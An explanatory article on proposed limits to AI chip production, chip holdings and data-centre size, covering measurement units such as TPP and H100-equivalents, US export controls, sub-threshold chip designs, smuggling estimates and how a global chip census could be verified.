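# Limits on AI chip production, chip stockpiles and the size of computing facilities

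## What limits on AI hardware restrict

Limits on AI hardware would restrict the number of specialised artificial intelligence (AI) chips that factories may make, that a country or company may hold, or that may work together in one place. They are usually meant to slow or cap frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, by rationing equipment developers need. Such limits remain proposals. As of December 2026, the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China and some other countries, but no international agreement limits how many chips the world makes or how many anyone may own.

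### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that AI models need. It does thousands of similar multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, and AI researchers adopted them between about 2010 and 2012. The chips used for frontier AI are housed by the thousand in data centres, not in home computers.

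These chips are used for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model. Most current models are neural networks, which contain very large sets of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights little by little until the model makes fewer mistakes. The first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Inference is running a finished model to produce answers, as when a chatbot plans someone's trip.

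Using a trained model to produce a single answer, which is called inference, takes far less calculation than a training run, but popular services produce answers for millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cited an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload, and one from Google that it took 60% of the energy the company spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Those figures are old and come from companies with unusually many customers, but they still show why a limit on chips would affect the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, since the same hardware does both.

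Every proposal uses two units, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP counts the total calculations done, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware does them, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. A training run is therefore measured in FLOP, and a chip or data centre in FLOP/s. The word "compute" obscures this difference because, as Bengio and colleagues note, people use it for both a measure of calculation and the hardware itself.

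### Four things a rule can limit

A government that wants to restrain AI by limiting computing power can restrict the production of new chips, stockpiles of existing chips, the number of chips in one place, or the computation used to train a single model.

| Type of limit | What it restricts | Usual measure | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cap | The flow of new chips | Chips, or their combined FLOP/s, per year | Chips already sold, and their use |
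| Holdings limit | The stock that a country or company owns, controls or uses | Chips, or their combined FLOP/s | Where the holder puts the chips, and their use |
| Facility limit | The concentration of chips at one site | FLOP/s, chip count or electric power | The number of sites |
| Per-run cap | The total calculation in one training run | FLOP | The number of runs, and all inference |

A country can comply with one of these limits while the quantities in the other rows keep growing. If every factory stopped making AI chips, owners would keep the chips they had and could gather them in one building. A company at the ceiling of a holdings limit could also put its whole allowance on one site. A facility limit alone would let it open more sites, and the strength of the limit would depend on how well distributed training works, which means training one model on chips at several sites joined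 by relatively slow links. A per-run cap leaves a developer free to buy any number of chips, train many models just below the cap, and run them for any number of customers.

Production limits also act more slowly than holdings limits. A production cap changes the world's stock of chips only gradually, because the stock at the end of a year equals the stock at its start, plus new deliveries, minus chips that failed or were scrapped. The cap does not by itself limit any one country's stock, since that country can buy chips from others. A holdings limit applies to existing chips from its first day, so a holder above the limit has to sell, switch off or destroy the excess.

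One former American rule set thresholds for both total computation and computing speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It also required them to report any group of linked chips in a single data centre that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies could exceed these thresholds as long as they told the government.

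### From chips to the largest possible run

Simple arithmetic connects the hardware a developer has with the size of the model run it can carry out:

**largest possible run = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that rate achieved × time**

With time in seconds, the answer comes out in FLOP.

The *number of chips* is how many work together on a training run, which may be far fewer than the developer owns. These chips exchange results constantly, and distance slows the exchange, so developers usually keep them in one large data centre.

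*FLOP/s per chip* is the maximum rate in the manufacturer's specification. A chip has several such rates, because it calculates faster when it stores each number with fewer digits. Developers have moved towards these shorter formats, some of which do not use floating-point numbers, so Sastry and colleagues prefer the general term "operations". Any legal limit has to state the number format in which the rate is measured.

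The *share of that rate achieved*, which engineers call utilisation, is always below one. A chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips, and a long run also loses time when equipment breaks down. Good software raises utilisation, while slow links between chips, known as interconnect, lower it.

*Time* is how long the run lasts.

Because the four factors multiply, a developer can make up for a loss in one with a gain in another. With half the chips and everything else equal, the same run takes twice as long. A limit on hardware alone therefore caps how much training a developer can do in a month or a year, but not the total size of a run, which also depends on how long the developer is willing to train. In practice that time is limited, because a company that stretched one run over several years would finish with a model it had designed years earlier,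 after rivals had moved on to better methods.

The formula also shows what each measure limits. Production caps and holdings limits restrict the number of chips or, if the rule counts performance, the number multiplied by the rate of each chip. A facility limit restricts that same product at one address. Restrictions on interconnect lower the share of the rated speed that a large group of chips can reach. A per-run cap limits only the result of the formula, so an inspector checking it must learn what the chips actually did. Hardware figures help with that check because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, someone who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a system of a given size.

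Training runs seem to have grown mainly because developers used more chips. The computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the faster growth to larger clusters of chips and the rising investment that paid for them. If this pattern continues, a cap on the number of chips would limit the main source of growth in training runs.

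A run's size is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's average error falls smoothly as developers add calculation, data and weights. Performance on a particular task is harder to predict, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of FLOP. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, which refines a model after pre-training, and from letting models calculate for longer while they answer. A per-run cap that counted only pre-training would miss both. A limit on chips would affect both, since both need hardware, but it could not target them separately from other uses.

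### Why hardware attracts regulators

In 2018, Tim Hwang, a writer on technology policy, was among the first to draw attention to hardware as a means of governing AI. Sastry and eighteen co-authors made the fullest early case for this in February 2024, in a paper led jointly by OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and three institutes at Cambridge. They argued that hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) for four reasons.

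Large installations are detectable. The paper's example was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, then a leading Nvidia chip. The cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a site needs permits and a power supply, and the largest data centres cost billions of dollars to build. Hardware is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. A chip has a physical location and can do only a limited amount of work at once, whereas anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

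An inspector can also count chips and look up their speed and memory, while there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. Finally, few firms can make AI chips, so a regulator would have few factories to watch. One manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced ones, and a handful of companies dominate several of the earlier and later steps in production.

*Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge announcement that accompanied the paper, drew a parallel with nuclear controls, which concentrate on a material that is slow, difficult and expensive to produce. The policy ideas included an international registry of chips, built-in limits on how many other chips each one can connect to, and ways to change the overall pace of AI progress. The authors called these ideas "exploratory", warned that each had drawbacks, and disagreed about which, if any, would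 be desirable.

The case is stronger for some of the four properties than for others. Chips are easier to count as they leave a factory than to find years later, and the Cambridge announcement raised the possibility of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Satellite images can reveal most data centres, but an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding the building does not reveal what its chips are calculating. Learning that would require reports from the operator and would raise privacy concerns. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that some dangerous models, such as narrow ones for military use, might need little hardware, and that controls could concentrate power among those who run them. As a safeguard, they proposed limiting controls to industrial-scale computing and exempting small users.

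### The position in December 2026

Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced any limits on AI hardware. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments would open a channel for discussing AI. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on the technology. He gave no details of their content or timing, and in the same appearance he promised to keep pushing for data-centre construction in the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The summit's only specific commitment was about military use of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes an understanding that no major military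 operation should begin without a person involved.

Even people who wanted a stricter agreement thought its prospects were poor. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow frontier development. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China, and that Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

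Export controls are the closest existing measure to limits on AI hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the terms by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. A rule in force since 19 November tightened them by extending licensing to chips for data centres in other countries that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

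These controls restrict who may receive or use American technology, but they do not cap the number of chips in the world. A manufacturer that cannot sell a chip to a Chinese buyer may sell it to an American one, and China may still make its own. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts the monthly capacity of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC at about 1.12 million wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) at the end of September, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That figure covers all the company's chips, in units of eight-inch wafers, so it does not show how many AI chips SMIC makes.

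The American-led Pax Silica initiative, which has 26 signatories, seeks to protect AI supply chains from dependence on China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes it as a non-binding political declaration.

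## Deciding which chips count and in what unit

A government that caps AI hardware has to define which chips count and how much of the cap each one uses. Existing rules and proposals use six main units. The table gives the score of one H100 in each unit, for the version Nvidia sells for large servers.

| Unit | What it measures | One H100 | What it lets slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Physical chips | 1 | Differences in performance |
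| H100-equivalents | Calculating speed relative to an H100 | 1 | Memory, links between chips, software |
| FLOP/s at a stated precision | Calculating speed in one number format | About 989 trillion at 16 bits | Speed in other formats |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Calculating speed multiplied by the length of the numbers | About 15,800 | Memory, links, software |
| Memory bandwidth | Data moved between memory and processor | About 3,350 gigabytes per second | Calculating speed |
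| Electrical power | Electricity drawn | About 700 watts, chip alone | Efficiency, and what the chips are doing |

Chips are easy to count, but it is not always obvious what one chip is. Cerebras sells a whole uncut wafer as a single processor, which a limit on the number of chips would count the same as a small accelerator.

Computing speed at a stated precision (the number of bits, or binary digits, in each number) is a better guide to what a chip can do. The American definition of a supercomputer from October 2022, as KPMG summarised it for exporters, set the threshold at 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

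### How TPP and H100-equivalents work

American export rules apply the same idea to single chips through TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers**

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by the bit length gives about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the chip's speed in a longer format.

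The legal definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses a chip's highest score if different number formats give different scores. It ignores the increase in advertised speed that some chips get from skipping zeros in their calculations. The speed is a theoretical maximum, normally the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature, so a manufacturer could lower a chip's score by understating its speed. Since January 2026, the bureau has required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment in certain sales to China.

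H100-equivalents are easier to picture than TPP, the American unit. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's maximum 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Its *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of roughly 36,000. Epoch notes that the two units usually agree, because doubling the length of the numbers halves the speed of most chips.

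The unit would still work after the H100 went off sale, as long as an agreement's text included the chip's specifications. The H100 had already fallen below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Power converts poorly into either unit. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, or nearly 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, use about 1,000 watts. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold 64,000 H100-equivalents or 100,000, depending on the chips and the cooling. Power readings also cannot distinguish AI from climate simulation or financial modelling, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance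 of AI Compute*, and nobody has published an error rate for trying to tell them apart. Utilities already meter power, which makes it useful for checking declared chips, but it works less well as the unit of a limit.

### Why training and inference rank chips differently

A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. Engineers describe this with the roofline model, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends for matching hardware to tasks:

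**achievable speed = the smaller of (maximum FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)**

An H100 must perform about 295 operations on each byte it fetches from memory to reach its full 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). Training can reach this ratio because the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to thousands of words of text. A chatbot writing for a single user applies each weight to only one word per fetch. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so the H100 runs at about a third of one percent of its maximum speed. Operators raise that share by serving many users at once, but memory often remains the bottleneck.

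The choice of unit can therefore change which of two stockpiles is larger. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, an article by a data-centre contractor. That makes it worth 1.3 H100s by TPP and 1.8 by memory bandwidth. Suppose one company holds three H100s and another holds two MI325Xs:

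| Holding | Combined TPP | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Three H100s | About 47,400 | About 10,050 GB/s |
| Two MI325Xs | About 41,600 | About 12,000 GB/s |

The H100s are better for work limited by calculation speed, which includes most large training runs, and the AMD chips are better for inference limited by memory. A cap measured in TPP would count more against the company with the H100s, even if the company with the AMD chips could serve more users.

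Since January the Bureau of Industry and Security has used both units for sales to China. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth test also has a gap, because it covers only DRAM, which normally sits on separate chips beside the processor. Groq's processor keeps its data in memory built into the processor. According to Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, it would score zero on a test of separate high-bandwidth memory, yet it moves 150 terabytes per second, roughly fifteen times as much as Nvidia's B200. They argue that such designs could deliver frontier performance while staying below official thresholds. The danger is probably modest for now, since they also expect GPU-based designs to dominate until at least 2028, and Groq's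 chips are built for inference, not training.

Total calculating speed already understates the growth of inference capacity. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that world capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Epoch's new inference index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A limit aimed at training could reasonably use TPP alone, but one meant to restrain the use of AI as well would also need a measure of memory performance.

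### Which chips to include

A rule could cover only accelerators sold for data centres. Extending it to gaming chips, ordinary processors and old stock would mean inspecting many more owners.

US export rules cover a broad range of chips, including GPUs, Google's TPUs, programmable chips and chips built for a single task. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts a chip if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Gaming chips above that threshold are still covered, though exporters can use a special exception for them.

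How a chip is marketed is a weak test of whether it should count toward a cap, because buyers can put gaming cards in servers. Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs 209.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), so five of them have a higher rated speed than one H100. They would draw about four times as much power, though, and they lack the fast links that let H100s work as one machine. Developers would struggle to train a frontier model on gaming cards, but the cards run smaller models well enough that anyone setting a strict limit on inference would have to consider them.

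Counting ordinary processors soon becomes unmanageable. In 2022, a lower tier of the American rules began at 8 trillion operations per second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), which is less than 1% of an H100's 16-bit speed. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made chips in this tier eligible for an exception meant for consumer communication devices. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis, and say further research would have to establish whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

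Old accelerators are a smaller problem if the limit is based on performance. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, counts as about a third of an H100. According to Epoch AI, the stock has grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total, even assuming no chip ever wears out. A cap in H100-equivalents could therefore leave out the oldest models with little error, whereas under a cap on the number of chips, each old chip would count as much against its owner's limit as the newest one.

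### Chips designed to fall below the line

Any threshold for a single chip gives manufacturers a reason to build chips just below it. Nvidia has repeatedly built such chips for China. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the A100's calculating speed, cut its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold it as the A800. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model.

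In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed link speed from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. With this measure, a manufacturer cannot escape the rule by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones, since each would have the same performance density as the original.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes as a downgraded chip designed to comply with the thresholds. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a TPP of 2,368. The rule's lower tier covered chips of modest density with a TPP of at least 2,400, and chips with a density of at least 3.2 and a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 met neither condition, since its density is only about 2.9 because Nvidia disabled much of the processor without shrinking the silicon.

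Measured by TPP, an H20 counts as 15% of an H100. But its memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes per second, is higher than the H100's, which makes it a strong inference chip. In April 2025 the American government required a licence to export it despite its low TPP, citing its memory and interconnect. Later that year the government announced that it would approve sales.

A chip below the threshold would not count toward a cap on total hardware. Seven H20s have slightly more combined TPP than one H100, so a country could assemble a large stock of computing power from uncounted chips. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China's Communist Party, called this "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". He proposed limiting China's total computing power as well as the performance of each chip it could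 buy.

Counting each covered chip by its actual performance removes most of the incentive to design chips just below a threshold, because a chip with half the TPP uses half the allowance. A minimum is still needed to exclude phones and laptops, and manufacturers could design chips to fall just below that too. Lowering the minimum reduces how powerful an exempt chip can be, but it gives inspectors more chips to track. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting frontier development, addresses part of this problem by applying a threshold to clusters of chips.

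### Keeping a limit in place as chips improve

A cap on the number of chips allows more computing power every time a manufacturer releases a better chip. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, which it helps design, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. If a cap had held shipments at the second-quarter number, the move to more powerful models would still have raised the computing power shipped by about a fifth in three months. A cap on chip numbers also rewards factories for making each chip as large and fast as they can.

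A fixed performance total does not loosen in this way, since a chip twice as fast uses twice as much of it. But what the hardware achieves within that total can still change, because better software gets more from the same FLOP/s and the balance between calculation and memory shifts. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that calculating speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years, but inference capacity has recently grown faster than calculating speed.

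Governments have replaced an outdated unit before. Export rules for computers once used a formula that inflated the scores of machines working with short numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with one based on 64-bit calculation, following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The new formula suited the scientific computers of the time, but it excluded by design the 16-bit and 8-bit numbers that AI developers later adopted.

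In the United States, one agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can revise the definition alone. It consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2023 changes and considered 43 public comments. Some commenters complained that only specialists could understand the rules. The bureau rejected a call for long notice periods, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. An international body that needed every member's consent would face the same stockpiling problem, probably with longer delays.

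A rule can schedule changes to its thresholds in advance. One American rule presumes that an advanced chip leaving a factory is restricted unless there is evidence otherwise, such as an estimate that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the switches that do the calculating. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled that figure to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A timetable avoids negotiating each change, but it relies on a forecast of how chips will develop.

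The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted annual revisions instead. American intelligence agencies would assess the best chip China could make in quantity, and the Bureau would permit sales of chips at most slightly better than that one, judged by TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and link speed. The United States alone would control the threshold, which suits an export control. Parties to a mutual limit would be unlikely to let a rival's intelligence agencies set the threshold, so they would need a joint technical body with authority to rate new chips and access to the laboratories that test them.

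## Counting the chips that already exist

A limit on chip holdings only works if the authorities know how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. In a chip census, owners would declare their chips and inspectors would check the declarations. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects chips already sold to be considerably harder to track than new ones.

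### How a census would work

Owners would begin by declaring the model, number and location of their chips. A few declarations would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Each declaration would need to list owner and user separately, because some large users, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's figures count those rented chips under the cloud companies, according to its *FAQ*.

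Census staff would then compare the declarations with manufacturers' production and sales records:

**missing chips = chips produced − chips declared − unsold stock − chips in transit − chips scrapped**

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The company records a sale when hardware reaches its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. A census of chips would therefore need every owner to declare its holdings as of the same day, or it would count some chips twice and miss others.

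Tax and customs records provide a separate check. Companies deduct the cost of servers from their taxable profits, and the exporting and importing countries each record the shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can infer from such a mismatch that hardware was probably diverted on that route, but not who has it now.

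The next step is a registry that links each chip's serial number to an owner and a site. When a chip was sold, the buyer and seller would both confirm the transfer, so neither could escape responsibility by making a false entry. Owners would also report chips they had scrapped or lost. An inspector who found an undeclared chip could then look up its last known owner.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could immediately start visiting the declared sites to count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips declared at a large site were missing, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of noticing. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers around the world.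 This would require new chips or an added processor, and strong protection for the secret key that proves a chip's identity.

An inspection's reliability depends on how well the inspector can identify each chip. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro in a case involving $510 million of equipment that allegedly went to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, prosecutors say the defendants deceived auditors about where the servers were. An electronic check of a chip would be harder to fool than a visual check of its label.

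Investigators would have to search for any chips that the records and visits failed to account for. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training could let many small sites train a model together.

### Why hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, treat this search as one part of enforcing any AI agreement. Their principle is that any collection of hardware large enough to break the agreement must be under a control regime. From this they derive three sub-problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden.

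They sort the measures in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 into 34 categories. Fifteen categories deal with monitored sites, eleven with new chips and eight with hidden ones. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations. Six include satellite surveillance, and the other two, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, have no measure for finding hidden hardware.

The study then looks for each sub-problem's "enforcement breaking point", the facility size at which the measures stop working. It finds none at monitored sites. Inspectors there can watch the chips through cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If doubts remain, they can cut the power. Lowering the threshold would add sites to monitor and raise costs, but the method would still work. Governments could also keep control of new chips, because they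 could halt production at the few suppliers if tracking failed.

Hidden chips are harder to find in smaller facilities, which are less conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. The search would mainly be needed at the start of an agreement, provided that controls on new chips worked from then on.

Their ranking covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Barnett points out that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement and refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A country that had declared all its chips would still have to convince its rivals that it had. A large military site that is visible to satellites but closed to inspectors might therefore be a bigger obstacle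 to a census than a small hidden one.

### How many chips could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which covers sales through the end of 2025. They report 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", but Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
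| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

Seven American companies account for nearly all of the first row: the five giants, the cloud company CoreWeave with about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Elon Musk's xAI with about 550,000. Epoch AI estimated these holdings without following individual chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe the chips as traced to their owners. Epoch started from Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, divided that half among companies using analysts' estimates, and checked the result against each company's capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13% because Meta's spending had grown so fast.

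Estimates of this kind can be wrong by enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April the group found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Epoch AI has been locating chips faster than Koopmanschap and Barten's paper suggests. They say Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. That matches an earlier count, in which Epoch placed 2.5 million of roughly 15 million at 13 American sites. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, put the share at 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million. By September, Epoch's *AI data centers* reported 44% of the world's capacity across 86 sites, and Epoch now lists 96 sites. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary facilities that Epoch has not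 studied yet.

The share of chips that could be missing depends on who would cooperate. If the seven large companies declare honestly, a reasonable upper limit is the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, or 22% of the total. Most of the chips in the "Other" row probably belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories, which would have little reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, leaving 5% of the total missing.

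As the stock grows, a gap of the same percentage means more hardware each year. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Epoch reported in November, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 5% gap would be 2.5 million.

### Financial records and smuggled chips

Legal purchases leave good records, because AI chips are expensive and most large buyers publish accounts. CoreWeave told investors that it grew from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI used those figures to work out the power drawn per chip, then estimated the company's 2025 purchases from its growth in megawatts. To test the estimate, it calculated that such a fleet should have earned $4.93 billion that year. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

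Smuggled chips are much harder to track because, as Barnett notes, they may lack the formal records that investigators would use to find them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

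These chips should already be in Epoch AI's world total, because it starts from what manufacturers sold. They would mostly fall under "Other", since Epoch assumes that none came from Nvidia's largest customers. On that assumption, smuggled chips make up between 9% and 48% of the "Other" row, and between 1.4% and 8% of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten's guess that 5% are missing is within the range for the world's stock.

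Other estimates vary widely. In a 2025 report, CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converts that to as many as 1.5 million chips, or more if they were older models. SemiAnalysis has not published a breakdown by model, so nobody can convert its figure into H100-equivalents with confidence.

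Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at less than half of one percent in recent court cases. But court cases include only what prosecutors have discovered, and half a percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would still be about 100,000.

Searches of written records have turned up a tiny fraction of these quantities. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. In shipping data for 2022 to 2025, it found another $13.4 million of Nvidia chips routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only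 chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so its totals are minimums.

Even a legal sale may not show where a chip ended up. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese companies. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. Sales records would list all the ordered chips as Megaspeed's, and only an on-site count could confirm or refute the allegation.

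The claim that chips leave ample financial records therefore holds for most of the world's stock. It is weakest for chips whose owners have already evaded the law, and those owners are also the least likely to answer a census.

### What satellites and power meters can find

Physical searches depend on heat. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it stands outside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes, assuming about 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent:

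| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10-megawatt facility stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a supermarket or an office block, and at a tenth of a megawatt, nothing visible from outside distinguishes the site.

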